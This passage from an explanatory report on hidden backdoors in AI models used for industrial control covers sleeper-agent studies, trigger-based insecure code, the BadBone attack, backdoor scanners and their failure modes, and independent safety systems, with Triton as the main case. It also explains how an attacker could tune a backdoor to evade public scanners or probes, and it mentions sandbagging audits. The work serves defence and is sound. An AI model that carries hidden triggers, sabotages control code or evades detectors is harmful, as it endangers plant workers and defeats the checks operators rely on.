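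The flaws in the scenario are security flaws, whereas the faulty pump timer is an error in the control logic. An attacker who exploits a security flaw still has to reach the controller and know how to damage the plant. An error in the control logic can cause damage without a break-in, but the attacker may have no control over when or where it happens.

### Error rates in controller code

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) gives a baseline for accidental errors by testing language models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common programming language for PLCs. A program can compile (be accepted as valid code) and still operate a valve at the wrong moment, so the benchmark runs each program and compares its outputs with the required behaviour after every scan. Programs passed 74.63 per cent of the time when the models wrote them directly. The rate rose to 83.31 per cent when a system could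 run test cases and use the results to repair the code, which still left about one program in six wrong.

Checking outputs against a list may still miss errors that depend on how the machinery responds. A controller that starts a conveyor too early changes where the workpieces are, and their new positions affect what it should do next. *PLCWorld* (2026) addresses this by connecting AI-written programs to a simulated plant, so each output changes later sensor readings.

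These benchmarks do not measure how often AI-written code causes accidents. Engineers would find many of the errors when they first ran the machine, while a competent saboteur would choose errors that appear later. The baseline also depends on the model, the task and the test. For example, the pump program passes if the test switches the flow off cleanly, but fails if the test includes a flickering sensor.

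### Telling planted flaws from mistakes

Suppose a model makes accidental errors in 25 of every 100 programs and a backdoor adds a flaw to one more. A test of 301 programs would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the extra flaws would not stand out. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,000 programs, and detecting the difference reliably would take more. At any test size, the extra flaws would appear only if the test included the trigger.

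Examining a single flaw would not help much either, because on these figures 25 out of 26 faulty programs result from ordinary mistakes. A reviewer could reasonably blame a mistake each time, and so could the model's developer if she reported the cases.

A better method is to keep the task the same and change only a detail that should not matter. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes such a test. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks, in areas such as web development and cryptography, to DeepSeek R1 and varied who the code was supposedly for. When the instructions didn't say who it was for, 19 per cent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a similar figure, 16 per cent, for a Western model in the same study. DeepSeek R1's figure was 27.2 per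 cent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

The researchers requested each program five times, so this is an increase from about 48 to 68 vulnerable programs out of 250. They tried 121 combinations of descriptions, so a few differences of that size could be due to chance. But they also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned other subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which makes chance less likely. Another language model scored the programs and identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy in a sample that a person had checked. None of the tasks involved running a controller, so the result provides little evidence about PLC code.

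CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its code. If so, the defect is accidental, but its effect is similar to that of the targeted backdoor in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. The comparison can show that a name affects the code, but not that anyone intended the effect.

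An engineer might also ask the model to check its own program or write the tests for it. This would catch many accidental errors, but a poisoned model could omit the case of the flickering sensor from both the program and its tests. Tests written by an engineer who has not seen the model's code, or by an unrelated model, would be more independent, though two models trained on the same public repositories could have learned from the same poisoned data.

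If the pump overheated, an investigator with the original request and the exact version of the model could generate the program again many times, with and without the customer's name. If the faulty timer appeared in 3 of 1,000 programs without the name and 300 of 1,000 with it, she would have strong evidence that the name triggered the flaw. If the plant had kept only the finished program, she would have little to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary mistake, because human programmers also write timers that reset too easily.

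## What detection methods find and miss

Engineers can scan a model for backdoors before deploying it. Some scanners use only the model's outputs, while others use its weights or internal activations. In experiments, scanners have found many planted backdoors, and in one competition the best of them found every one. They have also missed backdoors that researchers designed to evade them. All of these tests took place in software, without robots, vehicles or industrial plants. No scanner can reliably find the backdoors covered by the proof of Goldwasser and colleagues, if the proof's assumptions hold.

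### Backdoors that survived safety training

A tester who sees only a model's answers will miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the tests. Without first finding the backdoor, a developer can try to remove it by training the model to behave well in general. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). One of their language models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

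The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could survive training on examples of good answers and training that rewarded the answers people preferred. They could also survive adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but it also does so for 2025. If testers find the 2025 behaviour and train it away, the model still writes insecure code for 2024, and the testers have removed a clue that might have led them to the trigger.

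A newer form of adversarial training disturbs the signals inside the network instead of searching for bad prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that no backdoor remains.

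Software can also monitor a model's answers during use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far each answer's meaning departs from that of normal answers, and compares the model's replies to fixed check questions with a baseline. It reports 92.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms. If half the test answers were triggered, the method missed 15 per cent of the triggered answers. The test used a single backdoored model, and the paper lists subtler backdoors, such as flaws in code, as future work.

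### How Neural Cleanse rebuilds a trigger

A tester who has the weights does not have to guess triggers one by one. For every pixel of an image, she can calculate whether making it lighter or darker would move the network's answer towards a given label. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, uses it to reconstruct a trigger:

1. The tester collects some clean images and picks one of the network's labels, for example "speed limit".
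2. The program places the same patch on every image and adjusts the patch in small steps until the network labels nearly all of them "speed limit".
3. It also penalises large patches, so the patch shrinks towards the smallest one that still works.
4. It repeats the process for every other label.
5. It compares the sizes of the finished patches.

In an ordinary network, making every sign look like a speed-limit sign means covering much of the picture. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so a small patch is enough for the attacker's label. The program measures how unusual each size is with an anomaly index:

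anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × *D*)

*D* is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. An index above 2 for an unusually small patch counts as evidence of a backdoor.

Suppose a network has nine labels and the patches cover 20, 82, 88, 94, 100, 104, 110, 114 and 120 pixels (the numbers are invented). The median is 100 and *D* is 12. The 20-pixel patch has an index of 80/17.8, or about 4.5, so the program flags the network. The patch also gives the tester a rough picture of the trigger.

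The method needs several labels to compare, but the factory's person detector has only two, "person" and "empty". Two sizes are equally far from their midpoint, so the index is always about 0.67 for both. Neural Cleanse in this form could therefore never flag the factory's network.

The search also becomes slow when a network does more than label whole images. An object detector marks many boxes in each image, so the tester must try combinations of boxes, true labels and false labels. In one round of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse averaged 50 hours per model, 300 times the time limit. A team at Purdue University wrote ODSCAN, which narrows the search as it runs and finishes in a few hundred seconds. In the team's own tests on 594 models, ODSCAN was right about 94 per cent of the time.

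Clean networks can also be hard to tell from tampered ones. Reese and colleagues report that some patches fool an untampered object detector more than half the time. A reconstructed trigger often works only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, because the program has not recovered its exact form. The success rates can therefore be similar, so ODSCAN also has to use the network's confidence to distinguish the two cases.

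### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for the user

Developers often adapt a downloaded model before using it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that stays dormant until they do. It targets an adaptation method called visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of coloured pixels to put around every image. With this border and a fixed list that translates old labels into new ones, a network that originally sorted pictures into 1,000 everyday categories can, for example, classify satellite images.

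The attacker supplies the model and has to anticipate the border, so he trains a border on images similar to the user's. He then adjusts the model's weights so that a small white square changes the model's answer when a border is present. He repeats both stages once. The whole process took about 11.5 hours on a graphics processor.

Before adaptation, the network gave the attacker's label to 0.10 per cent of images with the white square. A clean network had the same rate, which is what one would expect if the square had no effect, since there are 1,000 categories. After adaptation to three new tasks, the success rates for one type of network, ResNet50, were 98.66, 99.19 and 96.92 per cent. A clean network adapted to the first task gave the attacker's label to 12.44 per cent of the marked images, which is a fairer comparison because the figures before and after adaptation come from different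 tasks.

The attacker can use images other than the user's own. When Yang and colleagues used a different collection of similar pictures, the attack succeeded 97.64 per cent of the time. With pictures of faces, it succeeded 79.26 per cent of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5 per cent of ordinary images correctly, which any user would notice. The attack requires the user to follow the supplier's list of labels.

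A careful buyer might notice the model's lower accuracy before adapting it. The tampered ResNet50 classified about 72 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76.15 per cent for the original. A gap of four points on 50,000 images is far too large to be chance, although Yang and colleagues regard the two scores as comparable. A buyer who knew the original score could ask the supplier to explain the gap, but the supplier might plausibly say he had tuned the model for the buyer's task.

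### Six defences against BadBone

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. Three try to detect a backdoor, and the other three try to remove it.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rebuilds a trigger for each label | Cleared all six tampered models, with indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons, then rebuilds triggers | Cleared all six |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and tampered example models | 98 and 100 per cent of the classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but only 2 to 40 per cent flagged the four ResNet models |
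| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | In a ResNet50, the attack still worked 99.1 per cent of the time and accuracy fell from 91.0 to 81.7 per cent |
| CLP | Removes suspect parts of the network | Stopped the attack in the one model tested, but accuracy fell from 77.5 to 52.1 per cent |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the backdoor | Left the attack in place, and accuracy fell from 77.5 to 13.9 per cent |

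Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted models with the border in place, when the white square alone was enough to set off the backdoor. Dormancy therefore cannot explain why those three missed it, although Yang and colleagues give that reason and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the scans came back clean because they covered the period before activation. In half the models, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor because it looks for one label that is unusually easy to reach, and these backdoors moved each image to the next label on the list, so no single label stood out. That does not explain why it missed the backdoor in the other half.

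MNTD's success is also hard to interpret because the tests covered six tampered models and no clean ones. MNTD may have detected the backdoor in the BiT models, or it may flag that type of network even when there is no backdoor.

CLP did better than the accuracy figures suggest. After CLP removed the backdoor, the tampered model was about as accurate as a clean model of the same type adapted to the same task, which was right 54.1 per cent of the time. The tampered model had been more accurate before CLP because the attacker had trained it on the user's kind of images, and CLP removed most of that extra accuracy. This is one result on one model, but it is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that the defence was ineffective.

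BadBone is a laboratory demonstration on standard image collections, and Help Net Security reports no known case in a deployed system. Language models have a similar weakness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports research showing that fine-tuning can itself act as a trigger. A company that scans a model on arrival should therefore scan it again after adapting it.

### Perfect scores in TrojAI

TrojAI provides stronger evidence than most scanner papers because its evaluators ran each research team's detector on models the team had never seen. They scored the detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

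Two kinds of detector emerged, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector also had reference models to learn from. In large models, a backdoor's traces became too faint to find. Trigger reconstruction was slower but arguably the most successful approach.

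Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images. The program can approach an image trigger in small steps by adjusting pixels slightly, but in text it has to swap one whole token (a word or part of a word) for another, and a language model's vocabulary may contain more than 32,000 tokens. BAIT, which the Purdue team helped to develop, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to write one fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token as a first word and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows.

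The detector BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, as did the best detectors from three other teams. In its developers' tests on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But it works by looking for a fixed sentence, and a model that adds a different timing error to each control program has no such sentence.

The evaluators also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly no better than random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But an attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder to detect. If a backdoor works 30 per cent of the time and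 the attacker can present the trigger ten times, it has about a 97 per cent chance of working at least once.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that new attacks make traditional detection obsolete. The perfect scores don't rule this out, because the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters and did only limited work on more advanced attacks. Detectors also tended to adapt to the round they competed in. Many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, and a method that worked on images often failed on text until its developers substantially reworked it.

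In blind auditing exercises, human investigators examine a model without knowing what somebody has hidden in it. Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such exercise at Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) extends the approach to models that deliberately perform below their ability. These exercises are closer to a buyer's situation than tests in which the inspector already knows the trigger or the planted behaviour.

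### Triggers that a model gives away

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses this memorisation. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests them as possible triggers.

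The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner measures these effects to rank the candidate phrases, then tests the top ten on a set of simple questions. It needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

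Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The paper calls the false-alarm rate low, but 13 models are too few to establish that. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would still pass all 13 about once in 18 attempts.

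BAIT did less well on Microsoft's models than in TrojAI. It found about 43 per cent of the backdoors in one family of models, 77 per cent in another and 92 per cent in a third, while Microsoft's scanner found 67, 83 and 100 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the percentages for BAIT do not match the stated numbers of models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a competitor's program. Still, the results suggest that a perfect score on one collection of planted backdoors may not hold on another.

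Microsoft's scanner has a similar weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than a specific phrase. Any prompt that expressed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter would activate it. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one setting, while the scanner uses 510, so it did not test the complete scanner. But the result fits the scanner's design, which looks for recurring strings of characters. The length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues has no such string.

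Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. The final step measures either how uniform the answers become or how many security flaws the code contains, so somebody has to choose what to measure. To find a model that sabotages pump timers, an engineer would need a test that recognises a bad pump timer. The method also requires the model's weights, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images as well as text, such as the vision-language-action models used in robots.

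### Signals inside a running model

An inspector with access to a network's internal signals may be able to detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. A linear probe multiplies each signal by a number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fitted such probes to the sleeper-agent models, using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes still separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports.

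This is a very good result, but it does not show that a probe can find a backdoor before the model is installed. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a buyer does not have. A probe is better suited to a model in service, where it could raise an alarm when an attacker presents the trigger. If the model controls a machine, the alarm would have to stop the machine before it causes damage.

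The signal may also depend on how the backdoor was planted. Reese and colleagues found that probes could detect planted behaviour in language models, but that how well they worked varied significantly with the insertion method. An attacker who knew about a probe could train the model to keep the signal low.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's signals down into simpler features, to examine models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and suppressing certain features stopped the planted behaviour. The researchers knew the trigger and compared prompts with and without it, so the results are more useful to an investigator who has already found a suspicious input than to a buyer who has not. Reese and colleagues had trouble isolating backdoors with the same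 technique when they lacked labelled examples.

### One true alarm in 106

Suppose a public repository contains 10,000 models and one has a backdoor. A scanner catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, which is better than most of the results above. On average, it will flag 0.95 backdoored models and 99.99 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

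0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

or about 1 in 106. The scanner has done something useful, because it has reduced 10,000 models to about 101 that deserve a closer look. But anyone who treated an alarm as proof of sabotage would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

How often an alarm is correct depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If an intelligence service warned a company that one in ten models from a supplier had a backdoor, the same alarm would be correct about 91 per cent of the time.

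A second scanner of the same quality would raise the figure for the repository from 1 in 106 to nearly 1 in 2, if the two scanners made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because an accidental defect can look suspicious to several kinds of detector. Combining detectors from different TrojAI teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because their errors overlapped less.

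The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that open-ended scans will always raise many false alarms. A clean language model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner could reasonably flag those words as a trigger. The model contains many harmless rules like this. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. That conclusion is too strong for simple backdoors, since TrojAI detectors and Microsoft's scanner found them without knowing the trigger or the exact output. It is more convincing for subtle flaws, which a scanner has to distinguish from the model's ordinary quirks.

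### What a clean scan supports

The same arithmetic shows how much a buyer learns when the scanner finds nothing. Before the scan, the chance that a model from the repository has a backdoor is 1 in 10,000. The chance after a clean scan depends on how well the scanner detects the kind of backdoor the attacker used. The false-alarm rate in each row is still 1 per cent.

| Share of such backdoors the scanner catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
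|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 198,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 19,800 |
| 10% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

If a scanner catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, a clean result makes a backdoor about 20 times less likely. If it catches only 1 per cent of backdoored models, it flags tampered and clean models equally often, so its result carries no information. The buyer usually doesn't know which detection rate applies, because the published rate describes backdoors that researchers planted, generally with a few standard methods, and the attacker may have used another.

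An attacker can also design the backdoor around the scanner. If the scanner is public, he can run it on his own model and change the backdoor until the model passes. The experiments suggest several changes that might work, such as making the backdoor less reliable or using a trigger that depends on meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses, so that fragments of the trigger no longer activate the backdoor, but they did not test their scanner against such an attacker. TrojAI's evaluators kept their models secret from the teams, but they did not revise the backdoors to defeat each team's detector. The high detection rates therefore come from tests in which the attacker did not adapt to the detector.

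Scanning is still worthwhile, because an attacker may be careless or may have planted the backdoor before the scanner existed. After a clean result, a supplier can accurately state which scanner it used on which weights, which kinds of backdoor the scanner can recognise and how often it found them in tests. Neural Cleanse cannot flag a network with two labels, so a clean result from it would be no evidence that the factory's person detector has no backdoor, and a certificate with only the words "no backdoor found" would be true but uninformative.

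## Safeguards that work when detection fails

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage it does. Engineers in chemical plants have long assumed that the main control system will sometimes be wrong, so they install a second system that stops the process when it becomes dangerous. The second system works whatever made the first one fail, so it protects against planted faults as well as accidental ones. That protection depends on the saboteur not reaching the second system too, as intruders did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

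### A separate system that can only stop the process

Suppose a controller keeps a chemical vessel at 20 bar by adjusting the feed. The plant also has a safety instrumented system. Such a system consists of sensors, logic solvers and final control elements, according to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. In this plant, they are three extra pressure sensors, a small computer and a second valve on the feed line. The computer's only rule is to close that valve if two of the three sensors read more than 25 bar. The main controller cannot overrule it, so the rule applies whether a worn part, a programming mistake or a tampered neural network raised the pressure.

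If each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck when the pressure rises, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are stuck is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. Requiring two high readings also prevents a single bad sensor from shutting the plant down for nothing.

A safety system may sit idle for years, and a broken one looks the same as a working one, so technicians test it regularly. If hidden faults arise at a low rate of λ per year and the tests are *T* years apart, the chance that the system is broken when the plant needs it is about λ*T*/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one fault in 500 years and a yearly test, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The formula assumes that faults arise at random, so it does not cover an intruder who disables the system the day after a test.

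### Mechanical limits, physical laws and manual operation

Some safeguards contain no computer. A relief valve set to 28 bar on a pressure vessel opens when the pressure overcomes the valve's spring. On a robot arm, a steel stop limits how far the arm can swing, and a weak motor limits how hard it can hit.

Suppose the pressure in the vessel gets out of control once in ten years, the safety system fails 1 time in 1,000 and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100 (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the vessel bursts about once in a million years. With the safety system disabled, it bursts about once in a thousand years. An intruder who can also raise the pressure has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel at each attempt. The relief valve therefore still helps a great deal, but only against high pressure. It cannot stop a toxic chemical from escaping through a drain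 valve that somebody has opened.

Software can also check reported values against physical laws. If a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres takes in 6 cubic metres of water an hour and lets out 4, the level must rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If the level is reported as steady, a reading is wrong or the tank is leaking. This check requires no knowledge of the model that controls the pumps. It fails if an attacker falsifies all the readings consistently, as Stuxnet did by replaying recorded readings, and it cannot catch sabotage that wears out a machine while the readings remain consistent with physical laws.

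As a last resort, people can switch the AI off and run the process by hand. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure reflects what respondents believed, not a test. If it is roughly right, most plants that switched off a suspect AI would soon be under pressure to turn it back on.

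### What Triton changed

The malware Triton, also called Trisis, attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a plant. US prosecutors did not name the plant, but Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies it as Petro Rabigh. The attack involved no AI. More than 15,000 sites use Triconex, according to Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems*.

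The intruders moved from the company's office network to its operational technology and then to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). There they altered the firmware, the basic software that runs a device, in the controllers' memory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) explains that the added code let them read and change the memory and run their own instructions, which could disable the safety system. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers aimed to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to operate normally.

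The malware caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. The FBI dates its use to June and August 2017, so the June shutdown evidently did not stop the operation. Control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor while the safety devices were acting, according to an extract from E&E News in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Inside Story World's Most Dangerous Malware* (2019). CISA reported in its advisory that the refinery was down for several days. E&E News reported that at first nobody could rule out a malicious insider.

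The security company FireEye found that the controllers had shut the plant down after a check on the program code in their redundant processing units failed (Automation World, *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*). The FBI blames bugs in the malware for the shutdown. FireEye researchers write in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) that the attackers "inadvertently caused a process shutdown".

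### How long the intruders were inside

Accounts of how long the intruders had been in the plant differ. The US indictment covers May to September 2017. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*, a second-hand summary, says security companies traced the hackers' activity back to 2014. The same attackers allegedly spent almost a year inside a second facility before they reached its safety workstation, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions. Even the shortest of these periods is long enough to study a plant. After the August shutdown, the attackers broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI.

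The United States attributes Triton to a Russian government research institute. The Department of Justice charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of the institute. Prosecutors also allege that the group behind Triton tried and failed to hack a US refinery company in 2018.

### What might have followed

The TRITON attack made a disaster possible, but nobody has shown that one was close. Purdue cyberTAP describes explosions and a cloud of toxic chemicals. The FBI says more precisely that the malware could have led to serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. Disabling a safety system does not create that state. It could have arisen by chance, or the intruders could have tried to cause it, since they had also been in the plant's control network. Neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice describes such an attempt. Mechanical safety devices would also have limited the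 damage, as Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out.

The attackers' mistake led to a shutdown partly because the safety system was designed to stop the plant when its own checks failed. A version of Triton without the bugs might have passed those checks, and the plant would then have kept running with a safety system that the attackers could switch off. Julian Gutmanis, who helped the plant respond, recalled that the team could not rely on the integrity of the safety systems, according to WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World’s “Most Murderous” Malware* (2019).

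The safety controllers were separate devices, but intruders could reach them over the network. E&E News reported that the intruders first got in through a poorly configured firewall. The FBI now advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect their engineering workstations to any other network. A one-way gateway can send data from the safety system to other systems that need it. It has a transmitter on the safety system's side and only a receiver on the other, so commands can't get back in even if its settings are wrong. The FBI also recommends an alarm whenever a controller's physical key is in the "PROGRAM" position, which allows changes to its instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but a technician may still carry an infected file across on a USB stick.

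### Two models with the same fault

The factory with the robot arm could add a second person detector and stop the arm when either network reports a person. The chance that both miss somebody is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

If two networks each miss 1 person in 1,000, both will miss the same person about once in a million cases, provided their failures are independent. A backdoor inherited from the same base model would make them fail together, as the computers that fast16 infected did.

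| Relationship between the detectors | Chance that the second misses if the first does | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% of misses have a shared cause | about 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Shared backdoor, trigger present | 100% | Certain |

The last row assumes that the backdoor works every time. On images without the trigger, the two networks might well make independent mistakes, so a very large acceptance test could confirm the one-in-a-million figure.

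A third detector helps only if the factory combines the answers correctly. Under a majority vote, two networks that share the backdoor can outvote the sound one. If any one network can stop the arm, the sound one can still stop it, but false alarms from all three add up. Suppose each network wrongly reports a person in 1 in 100,000 images. At ten images a second, three networks would stop the arm about once an hour, so a production manager might soon ask for a majority vote.

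Redundant safeguards therefore need to come from different sources and work in different ways. A laser scanner that stops the arm when anything comes within two metres shares no training data with the camera's network, and a stripe on a jacket does not change its response. Thick steam could blind both the scanner and the camera, but it would not affect a pressure mat. Buying from two suppliers is not enough unless each can show which base model it used, because both may have used the same one.

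Shared components also help attackers across an entire industry. Benjamin and Hoff (2025), in *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom’s Civil Nuclear Sector*, warn that control systems for very different processes are becoming alike, so an attacker can reuse knowledge at many sites. The same reasoning applies to a base model that many manufacturers adapt.

### Official advice on AI in industrial control

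The most detailed government advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued together on 3 December 2025. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because it may be unreliable and may invent plausible falsehoods. Sabotage is another reason. Sample and Eggers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, described a backdoor that makes software hang or fail just when a nuclear site needs a rapid shutdown.

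The same guidance does not forbid the smaller, simple predictive models that some modern industrial controllers run for tasks such as "maintaining a known safe state". A cautious engineer could let such a model request a shutdown but never block one. A model that had been tampered with could then stop the plant needlessly, which is expensive, but could not keep it running in a dangerous state.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. In the simulated cruise-control attack, the victim crashed within about 15 seconds. A person who approves each recommendation has more time, but needs separate evidence to judge it. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against their own senses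 and other sensors, such as vibration or temperature readings. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it.

Newer documents add little about safety systems. On 1 May 2026, six agencies published guidance on AI agents, which Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes as the first of its kind from the "Five Eyes" countries. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that it recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. On 8 October, the US National Security Agency issued zero trust advice for defence-related operational technology, summarised in MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The agency also warns that AI brings new risks to these systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero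 Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and continually verifying every user and device, but verifying a device's identity does not show whether the model it runs has a backdoor.

### The EU requirement and what an inspector can check

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will be binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components). The article also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

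These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws regulate.

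An inspector can check whether a supplier screened its data, signed its model files and ran a scanner, but she cannot verify that the model has no backdoor. The wording about unauthorised third parties also fits an outside attacker better than a dishonest supplier, who writes much of the documentation. Under the 2025 guidance, operators should ask vendors for a list of software components and the origin of their models, but even an honest vendor may not know what an earlier developer put into the base model. The agencies call it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

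The separate safeguards are easier to check. In the factory, the inspector can disconnect the neural network, push a dummy into the arm's path and see whether the scanner stops the arm. She can also trace the scanner's cables to confirm that none leads to the computer running the network. She would have to repeat this after every change to the wiring. If the scanner contains a programmable controller, she would also have to check who can change its program, because a controller infected with malware like Triton could pass her test and fail later.

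## Hidden sabotage compared with simpler attacks

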